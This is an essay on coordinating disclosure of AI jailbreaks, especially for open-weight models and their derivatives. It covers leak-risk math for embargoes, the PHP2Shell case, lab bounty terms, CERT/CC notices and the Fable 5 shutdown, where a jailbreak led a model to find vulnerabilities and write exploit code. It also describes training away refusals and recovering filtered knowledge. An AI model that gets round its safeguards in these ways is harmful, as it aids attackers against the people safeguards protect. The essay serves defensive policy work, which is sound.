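Maiwald and colleagues experimented on protein models, which learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text. They trained models of five sizes without any viral proteins, then measured the cost of restoring the missing ability. For the largest, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79. It took three to six times as much computing as the next size down, which had 650 million parameters. If the cost grew only in proportion to size from there, restoring the ability in a model with 300 billion parameters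 would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. Going from these protein models to large chatbots is a big extrapolation, but Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They leave out the cost of finding the data. Most viral sequences are public, but data for another subject might be much harder to get.

Developers may be able to do more than filter the training text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

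| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The trend is encouraging, and the general ability of the models hardly suffered. But every model gave way in the end, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest one had read in training. Glarou and Jaggi stress how small these budgets are. (They are also far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams used different models and measured recovery differently, so the figures don't belong on one scale.)

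Filtering doesn't work for everything either. In the research Casper and colleagues review, it has worked for whole fields of science but not for niche topics or simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or readiness to answer harmful requests. One attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody yet knows how well it can separate skills that are both useful and dangerous, such as finding security holes in software.

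Where filtering works, the model contains little information about the filtered subject, so an attacker can't recover the subject just by stripping out the refusals or using a jailbreak. Keeping the jailbreak secret therefore protects very little on that subject.

The exception is a model that can look things up. Casper and colleagues report that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An agent with web search may find such a document by itself, and then its refusals and the host's filters are the only safeguards left. A secret jailbreak would be valuable to someone attacking such an agent on a host's servers. But someone with their own copy could train the refusals away very cheaply and give the model the same document.

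## When does notifying people leak the exploit?

A finder who keeps a jailbreak secret protects nobody, because hosts can't filter an attack they don't know about. But each party the finder warns might leak it, by accident or on purpose.

### The chance of at least one leak

In CERT/CC's calculation for software embargoes, a finder tells *n* parties, and each independently leaks with probability *p*. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

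| Chance that each recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Nobody knows *p* for the makers of derivatives, but the formula shows how reliable they would have to be. To notify the makers of 500 popular derivatives and keep the chance of a leak below 10%, a finder would need each maker to have at most about a 1 in 4,700 chance of leaking. That is a lot to expect of hobbyists who have never handled a security report.

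The formula assumes that recipients leak independently, but they often don't. If they all discuss the flaw in one chat channel, a single intruder there makes them all leak at once. For a given *p*, this correlation makes a leak less likely overall. If 100 recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking, and always leak together or not at all, the chance of a leak is 1% instead of 63%. But the shared channel probably raises *p*, since it adds another way for the secret to get out. Recipients also influence each other. Someone who thinks the secret is already partly out has less reason to keep the rest of it, so a small leak can lead to a bigger one.

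The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak. If 99 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 50% chance, the overall chance of a leak is 55%. Leaving out that one recipient reduces it to 9%, so vetting recipients can matter much more than shortening the list.

If each recipient has the same small chance of leaking every day, the risk of a leak depends on the number of recipients multiplied by the number of days. Telling 90 parties five days before publication is about as risky as telling ten parties 45 days before.

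### When to tell the next party

Adding one recipient to a list of *n* raises the chance of a leak from 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹. The difference is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that the new recipient leaks and nobody else does. The finder should tell the next party only if

*B* > *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ × *L*

where *B* is the harm that the party's early action averts and *L* is the harm that a leak would do.

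*L* and *B* are both smaller than they first appear. If the finder plans to publish on day 45 and the exploit leaks on day 40, *L* covers only the extra harm done in those five days. *B* covers only the harm the recipient prevents by hearing early instead of on publication day.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leak would lead to 1,000 extra harmful uses of various models and each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking. Telling the first party then adds 10 expected harmful uses. A host whose filter would prevent 200 should hear about the jailbreak, but a hobbyist whose early action would prevent only two should not. The exception is if the hobbyist's chance of leaking is nearer 0.1%, because telling them would then add only one expected harmful use.

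The rule can mislead a finder who has already told too many people. After 100 recipients, each with a 1% chance of leaking the exploit, the next one adds only 0.37 percentage points to the chance of a leak, because the secret has probably leaked already. The finder should therefore start with the parties who would prevent the most harm for the risk they add, and stop at the first who fails the test.

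For a small model that anyone can strip of its safeguards, both *B* and *L* are close to zero, so it hardly matters whom the finder tells. If the same jailbreak works on a powerful closed model, *L* includes the harm people could do with that model. The finder then has a strong reason not to tell a hobbyist who runs only the small model.

### The PHP embargo

A recent software embargo shows how many ways a secret can get out. More than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, by some estimates cited in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

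In 2024, a PHP developer noticed signs of a flaw while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix had drawbacks. The security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one, and the work stalled repeatedly over months, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. Wiz, another security firm, sent further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September.

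Finders are parties to an embargo too, and nobody can choose them all in advance. Moussouris (2026), who helped organise the 2008 disclosure of a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, makes this point in *PHP2Shell*. The developers chose patches that didn't obviously reveal the flaw, and the finder begged other researchers not to speculate in public. But a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out.

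The PHP flaw stayed secret for about two months. Then, on Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the flaw that night with its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). Chainguard received the full details the next day and began helping to test the fixes. Moussouris says that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosure.

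On the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. One person who posted them on the forum Hacker News later apologised, saying they hadn't known about any embargo and had only wanted to alert people who update PHP every four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that several users leaked the numbers.

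PHP's developers announced that fixes were coming and moved the release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted it, but copies kept circulating, and the Foundation says they helped others develop attacks faster.

Chainguard published software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed release at 14:00. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance so that its users could update as soon as the flaws became public. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors had been keeping to the embargo.

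### Were attackers already using the flaw?

Lorenc gave three reasons for releasing early: how easily his company, Chainguard, had found the flaw, how much was already public, and reports from several security vendors that they had seen exploits in use. He said the disclosure guidelines allowed an early release once there was evidence of exploitation. Adermann replied that the vendors had reported only probing and attempted exploits, and that nobody had confirmed a working one. Lorenc also says he notified the group immediately, while Adermann says nobody communicated with the PHP team. Both could be true if the group Lorenc told didn't include that team.

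Attackers were trying before the patch came out. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that OffSeq's decoy servers received a request resembling an exploit about 16 hours before the patch, but the decoys couldn't show whether the attack would have worked on a real server.

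On 22 October, after millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none had worked yet, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). By 28 October, attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). These breaches don't show that anyone had succeeded before the patch.

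So Adermann seems right that nobody had confirmed a working exploit, and Lorenc had reason to worry all the same. Barnes thinks Chainguard made the wrong call, because someone is always probing, and an embargo that ends whenever they do is no embargo at all. That is persuasive about ordinary probing. But an attempt aimed at an unpublished flaw is more worrying, because whoever makes it must know or have guessed something about the secret. The first attempt came three days before the catalogue numbers circulated, so either information had already leaked or somebody had found the flaw independently. (It could also have been a researcher testing a real server.)

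Even so, Chainguard was in a poor position to decide alone, because people who could use its software got the fix early while people who relied on other distributors bore the extra risk. Parties to an embargo need to agree at the start on what counts as exploitation and who can end the embargo.

None of these leaks required a malicious recipient. A researcher dropped a hint, a forum user didn't know the rules, a finder published a video by mistake, and a distributor thought it was doing the right thing. A finder who considers only who might leak the secret on purpose will therefore underestimate *p*.

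### Accidents, and embargoes that hold

The finder can also leak the flaw while trying to report it. On 20 and 21 October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, sent reports of six Linux flaws to public mailing lists. One report included a working exploit for a flaw whose fix had not yet been merged, according to *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026). The reports were apparently sent to a public list by mistake instead of the private security list, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). A finder writing to hundreds of model makers, many of whom have no private contact address, would have many chances to make the same mistake.

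Many embargoes hold for at least about a week. Openwall (2026) publishes records for the private list that tells Linux distributions about flaws in advance. Between January and October 2026, the list handled 139 embargoed reports, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. Many of the flaws became public on or close to the planned date.

Some embargoes failed within hours. Dirty Frag, a set of Linux flaws, was reported to the list in May with a request for five days' secrecy, but it stayed secret for only about four hours. Another flaw that month became public after less than three and a half hours, instead of the planned five days or so. The list's members may not have been to blame for the Dirty Frag leak. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, jefftk explains that a developer had fixed the problem in public code without mentioning security, and an outsider noticed the change, worked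 out what it meant and made it public.

These records suggest that a finder can trust a vetted group to keep a secret for about a week, but they don't show that the makers of several hundred derivatives, who have never worked together, could keep one for 45 days.

### If AI can find the flaw anyway, why keep it secret?

An embargo protects less if outsiders can easily find the same flaw themselves. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, raised this on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

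Later in the thread, Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, added practical reasons for making reports public at once. The people handling reports in private couldn't keep up with the flood of AI-assisted ones, which was causing more accidental leaks. Developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Immediate publication would also let more people work on a report.

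Tarreau (2026) went further, arguing in the same thread that embargoes now work against security, because while developers wait, users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the same problem. A determined attacker could run a small model several times, so limiting access to the strongest models wouldn't help much. Tarreau proposed instead to remove unnecessary detail from the description of a fix, then merge and release the fix. According to Coopersmith (2026), maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers seemed to agree with Stanley.

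Other participants doubted that rediscovery was so easy. Dahlman (2026) distinguished a flaw that a small model can find on a desktop computer from one that takes tens of thousands of dollars of computing on a frontier model to find. Someone posting as ROI AI (2026), who had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack, said Stanley had not called any of them invalid or a duplicate. Some of Stanley's colleagues argued that new information takes about six months to get into a public model, longer than OpenStack's 90-day maximum embargo. Some business contracts also promise that the provider won't train on customers' prompts.

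Dahlman also denied that ending embargoes would speed up repairs. AI makes flaws easier to find than to fix, and constant public emergencies would interrupt the people doing the fixing. ROI AI said it would not have reported one serious bug had it known that OpenStack would make the bug public. Perez (2026), of the Linux distribution Debian, pointed out that with Tarreau's quiet fixes, downstream projects get no warning and miss some of the changes that matter for security.

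The PHP case partly supports sceptics of embargoes. Calif and OpenAI reported the same fault on the same day, and Chainguard needed only a night. But the first two were examining PHP closely, and Chainguard knew there was something to find. A stranger choosing at random among thousands of programs has a much harder job. Developers had also known about the fault since 2024 without finding a way to exploit it, which suggests powerful AI tools made a real difference in 2026.

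Stanley kept embargoes but reminded colleagues to avoid them unless necessary and to be careful with public AI services. That seems sensible, and the break-even rule supports a similar policy. Let *q* be the chance that an outsider finds the flaw and spreads it before publication, whatever the recipients do. The added chance of a leak from telling one more party is then (1 − *q*)*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *q* is 50%, telling the first party in the invented example adds five expected harmful uses instead of ten. The benefit of telling that party also rises, because attackers may already have the flaw. When a flaw is easy to rediscover, there is therefore more reason to warn more defenders sooner and to keep the embargo short.

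It is unclear how often two people find the same jailbreak. Rediscovery should be easier on an open-weight model than on a hosted one, because an attacker with the weights can run an automated search for as long as they like without anyone noticing. But most people already assume that an open-weight model has jailbreaks, so hearing that one exists tells them little. A hint about what kind of jailbreak it is, or which models it works on, would help an attacker much more.

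### Trusted partners and governments

A finder can try to lower *p* by telling only vetted partners. Microsoft does this through its Active Protections Program, which gives security firms details of flaws early so their products can block attacks. In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, about a day before Microsoft released that month's patches. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details.

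The timing is suspicious, as it was for Bytecoin, but it doesn't prove that a partner leaked. Researchers had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so people other than the partners knew about the flaws. In August 2025, Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those partners would instead get a general written description when the patch came out. The change reduced what the riskier partners could leak and the time they had to leak it, without dropping them.

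Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required the makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. A maker that complies therefore shares an embargoed flaw with the state before most embargoes end. The rule also forbids people to give unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

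The rule covers security vulnerabilities in hardware and software and does not mention jailbreaks. On a natural reading, it excludes most of them, since a chatbot that answers a forbidden question hasn't given anyone access to a system. Companies often make the same distinction. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, for example, covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, and excludes jailbreaks. But a jailbreak that makes an agent hand over its user's files looks much more like an ordinary vulnerability, and a Chinese regulator could treat it as one.

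This matters because Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese companies. Microsoft could send its Chinese partners less information, but someone who finds a jailbreak for Qwen can hardly avoid telling the company that makes it. The ministry would gain little from a jailbreak that works only on Qwen, whose weights are public, and more from one that also works on closed American models or on agents that other people use.

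If the rule covers the jailbreak, it could also stop a finder in China from warning foreign makers of derivatives. A foreign maker might argue that the exception applies because it makes its own product, but a cautious finder may not want to rely on that argument. Other governments could receive jailbreak reports too. CNAS has proposed that the US government test reported jailbreaks before authorising disclosure, which would put many jailbreaks in one place and create a very attractive target for intruders.

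### When the message is the exploit

People who learn about a code flaw may still have to work out how to exploit it. German officials found PHP2Shell more complicated to exploit than expected, even after the patches and the video of Calif's attack were public. That difficulty gave defenders some time after the leak.

Notifying people about a jailbreak can leak the exploit, because the text of the jailbreak may be all an attacker needs. If a universal jailbreak is one fixed block of text, anyone who receives it can easily pass it on or paste it into a chatbot. Some jailbreaks take more skill, such as those that depend on a long conversation or a program that adapts its prompts. A short description of one of these might not be enough to reproduce it.

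The maker of a derivative will also have the attack inputs, unless the finder can arrange the testing some other way, and ordinary work can expose them. A maker might paste the text into a public AI service to ask for help, as OpenStack's developers did with embargoed reports. Dahlman warns that coding assistants may read files on a developer's computer without asking, and those files could include the inputs. Someone who trains a model to refuse the jailbreak might, out of habit, upload the training examples with the model.

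People told about a jailbreak usually have less to gain from it than people told about a blockchain flaw. There are no coins to steal and, for most derivatives, no price to bet against. But posting a new jailbreak can earn attention online, and some people think AI models shouldn't refuse requests at all.

Some of those people make derivatives. Makers who have deliberately removed a model's refusals have no use for a warning, so *B* is zero. They may also see publishing the jailbreak as a public service, particularly if it works on closed models that only their developers can modify. They fail the break-even test by a wide margin.

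Makers who might publish the jailbreak are hard to recognise. Model names are an unreliable guide, and someone who publishes an ordinary medical fine-tune may privately dislike all safeguards. Suppose a list of 500 makers includes five such people whom the finder hasn't spotted, and each independently has a 50% chance of publishing the jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them does is 97%, however careful the other 495 are.

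A leaked jailbreak is also harder to recover from. After their leak, PHP's developers could release their patch a day early because it was nearly ready. If a jailbreak leaks three days into an embargo, the finder has no patch to release, and the hosts that have already built a filter may be the only ones ready for it.

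## Where jailbreaks are reported today, and who is told

A finder who doesn't want to choose among hundreds of recipients could report the jailbreak to the model's developer or a coordinator and let them decide who else should know. Hosts and makers of derivatives then hear about it only if the recipient passes the report on or lets the finder do so. As of late 2026, a finder can't count on most recipients to do either.

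### The labs' own programmes

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but these often exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude them. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks independently, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Both know the system well but would benefit from the changes they want.

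They consider OpenAI and Anthropic the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each chooses who can take part, requires a confidentiality agreement, and grades findings by criteria that participants can't see. OpenAI's terms read: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its express consent, even after it has fixed them.

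These terms can stop a finder from warning anyone downstream. OpenAI runs closed models and also publishes gpt-oss, and one jailbreak could work on both. If a finder submitted it through the bounty, OpenAI could add a filter to its own services, but the finder would need OpenAI's consent to tell anyone who hosts or has fine-tuned gpt-oss. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether participants may even tell another lab that its model has the same weakness.

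Some secrecy is reasonable, because a participant who publishes too early could put users at risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other labs. For an open-weight model, the exceptions would have to include hosts and makers of derivatives, because they run the copies that the developer can't fix.

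After the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026, Anthropic opened another programme on much looser terms. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected vendors about the jailbreak. If a jailbreak for Qwen also worked on Fable 5, the finder could report it to Anthropic and still warn Alibaba and the main hosts. A hobbyist who has fine-tuned Qwen may not count as a vendor, so the finder should ask. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports and doesn't accept reports about weapons through this programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risks.

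Anthropic also has an ordinary security bounty, which in May 2026 excluded jailbreaks and gave an email address for reporting them. Under its rules, researchers may not tell third parties about a flaw in Anthropic's systems until the company agrees in writing, but they are free to report similar flaws in other organisations' services. A similar rule for jailbreaks would suit open-weight models well, because a finder could tell the maker of a Qwen derivative about its weakness without revealing that a closed model had it too. An earlier Anthropic programme, whose terms are on the bounty platform HackerOne, asked researchers to send a separate report to every affected organisation.

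Google has said it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found they could report individual bad answers but couldn't describe a jailbreak method. They got no acknowledgement from the thumbs-down button. They also dispute Google's reason, since a defender can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

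They seem right about hosted models. Google's view is more accurate for copies of Gemma on other people's machines, where no quick fix will reach most users. But that is a reason to set up a way to warn those users, and a feedback button in Google's own products doesn't provide one.

SpaceXAI has an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the results, and received only an automated reply. Gleave has more success through personal contacts at several labs, but the labs still dispute how severe his findings are, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

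Companies may have a legal reason for keeping quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove the developer negligent. A developer that warned hundreds of hosts and makers of derivatives would be sending that record to all of them. Silence has legal risks too, because someone harmed by a derivative could ask why the developer warned nobody about a jailbreak it knew of.

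### When CERT/CC wrote to seven companies

In March and April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) told seven companies about two jailbreaks, one called "Inception" and one unnamed, that worked on several chatbots with almost the same wording. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI heard 50 days before publication on 25 April, Meta heard 38 days before, and X heard 17 days before.

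Only DeepSeek's entry contains a reply. DeepSeek thanked the reporter, called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability, and said it would keep improving its model's protection. The notice lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, though its main text includes DeepSeek among the services where that jailbreak worked. A maker of a DeepSeek derivative who checked only the status column would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to test.

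The notice also says that various vendors provided statements and changed their services, so some of the other six may have sent replies that CERT/CC didn't publish. The public entries for Mistral and Meta, which also release open weights, are blank.

CERT/CC's list of vendors includes no hosts or makers of derivatives. It also omits Microsoft, although the notice names Microsoft's Copilot assistant as affected by both jailbreaks. Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so Microsoft was the nearest thing to a downstream company in the case. Microsoft may have heard about the jailbreaks some other way, perhaps from OpenAI.

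CERT/CC can notify far more people than this, as it did over Log4j. It rated the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own, which may be why it didn't look further. Deciding where to stop would also have been hard, since the jailbreaks worked on models with no common ancestor.

Jailbreak notices still seem to be rare. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists 15 notices published between 7 August and 16 September 2026, and none of their titles mentions a jailbreak. Two concern ExLlamaV3 and Hugging Face's Transformers library, which people use to run open-weight models. Both describe ordinary code bugs, which a maintainer can fix in an update for users to install. Someone who runs a derivative may therefore get an official notice about the program that loads it but not about the model itself.

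### Sending one report to several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system meant to spare finders from contacting every company separately. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, and nine had a way to make them public. But the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Only two of the forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. Without that information, a recipient can't tell how long it has to act.

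The comparison included forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none run by Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models) or Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues cite separate research on AI companies' disclosure policies, in which many companies had no clearly defined channel.

With FLARE-AI, a finder fills in one form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Once the finder names the affected model, the system suggests sending the report to its developer and to relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The finder picks the recipients and can send them all the same machine-readable report. The design gives developers the full technical details and databases only what is public, which limits what a careless recipient could leak.

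For a jailbreak in Qwen, this would put Alibaba on the list but not the people who have built on Qwen. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning. Someone who finds a jailbreak could list some derivatives separately as affected systems, but would first have to find those derivatives. Researchers who tried early versions of the form weren't sure whether to select each model individually, even when the flaws were in several well-known models.

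Alibaba might not be easy to reach this way either. The consultation was mostly with North American and European organisations, and the AI developers in it were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. A system built around their needs could still email Alibaba, but nobody knows whether Alibaba would treat the message as urgent.

A FLARE-AI report could travel further downstream in two ways, one of which is through CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Specialists there review each report and, if they think it warranted, contact affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build other people's models into their products). Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering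 Institute, who advised the project, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one system usually isn't checking whether other vendors and integrators have it too.

The other way is through Hugging Face. Avijit Ghosh, one of FLARE-AI's four lead developers, works there, and the university lists model-hosting sites among the possible recipients. Hugging Face hasn't publicly committed to emailing the makers of derivatives as part of FLARE-AI.

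FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A finder could still use it to write a report and work out where to send it. They estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. That is tedious but possible for a dozen labs and large hosts, but at the same pace, telling 500 makers of derivatives would take about six weeks.

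### Sharing among the largest labs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lets its members share jailbreaks privately. The firms signed an agreement in March 2025, and six have taken part in a pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result.

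The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the group had earlier arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. Six companies that know each other are a good group to trust with an embargo. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 0.6%.

But a finder outside these companies can't submit a jailbreak to the group directly, and the developers of many popular open-weight models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot, aren't members. The group plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier companies, so the maker of a medical fine-tune is unlikely to be among the first outsiders told.

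Amazon and Microsoft run cloud services that offer other developers' models, so warning them could protect more people than warning another lab, depending on what they are allowed to do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the permitted uses, which include improving safeguards, testing models and looking for flaws in a company's own systems. Amazon or Microsoft could probably add a filter under those terms. The list does not include warning customers or people who have built on a member's model. Meta might therefore learn of a jailbreak in Llama through the Forum and hesitate to tell the makers of Llama's derivatives, though the full agreement may permit more than the published summary does.

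### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the Commerce Department's order came three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company says it suspended everyone's access because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

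Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work that its filters blocked as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but checking what other models can do is a sensible way to test whether a jailbreak makes anything new possible.

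It also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but wrongly flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access returned the next day. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed in return to search for weaknesses in its own security, involve officials in later releases and report misuse.

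Nineteen days after the order, every copy of Fable 5 had a filter. Moonshot could have trained an equally good filter for Kimi, but somebody would have had to tell the people running their own copies that it existed.

### How severe is it?

The episode left the government and the company without an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each step is meant to be several times worse than the last. Four scores go into it:

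- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation reflects how little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it.
- Discoverability reflects how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds the Log4j flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the model gives an attacker nothing new.

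This rule would put many jailbreaks of small open-weight models at CJS-0, since an attacker can download a version without refusals. That score is right for an attacker who just wants the model's answers, but too low for a jailbreak that lets a stranger take over somebody else's AI agent. Anthropic designed the scale for attackers who use the model themselves, so a score of zero doesn't prove that nobody needs a warning.

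A jailbreak's discoverability score depends partly on what the finder does. It can be zero if a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak confidential, and it is at its maximum if the jailbreak is public. Each additional recipient could raise the score, so a severity score calculated before notification may be too low afterwards.

Assessors can also raise the final level if no fix is expected soon. Jailbreaks that affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model would often qualify, because many people won't install a fix even when one exists. Two jailbreaks with the same four scores could then get different levels, depending on whether the model is open or closed.

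CNAS has proposed a similar set of four measures. Universality is how many requests the jailbreak works for, and depth is whether it works in single exchanges, longer conversations or long tasks by an agent. The other two are "unlocks", which is how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion. Measuring depth would help operators of agents, who need to know whether a jailbreak works beyond a single exchange.

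Neither scale measures how many models or products the jailbreak works on, so a jailbreak that affects one model could receive the same score as one that affects 500. This number matters much more to someone deciding how many people to warn than to a developer deciding how quickly to fix its own service.

### Should one organisation handle every report?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of this work within a few years. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade all reports by one standard. It would then tell all affected labs and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the labs share defences. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the labs provide, and publish figures on how long each model took to fix.

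A lab that runs its own programme can forbid a finder to tell the lab's competitors, or quietly decide that an embarrassing jailbreak is minor. The clearinghouse would prevent both. It could also notice when several people had reported the same jailbreak, which would suggest that attackers could find it too.

As described, though, it would tell labs and governments, not hosts or makers of derivatives. Its timetable also depends on the labs being able to fix the problem during the embargo. For an open-weight model, the organisation would have to decide who counts as affected and what to wait for before ending the embargo, since most copies will never be updated. It could start by treating the main hosts as it would labs.

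An earlier proposal would notify more of the people downstream. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes an AI Disclosure Coordination Center that would send reports to everyone with a part in fixing a flaw, including data providers and system developers. The paper acknowledges that listing them all is hard, because companies often build models into products without the public knowing.

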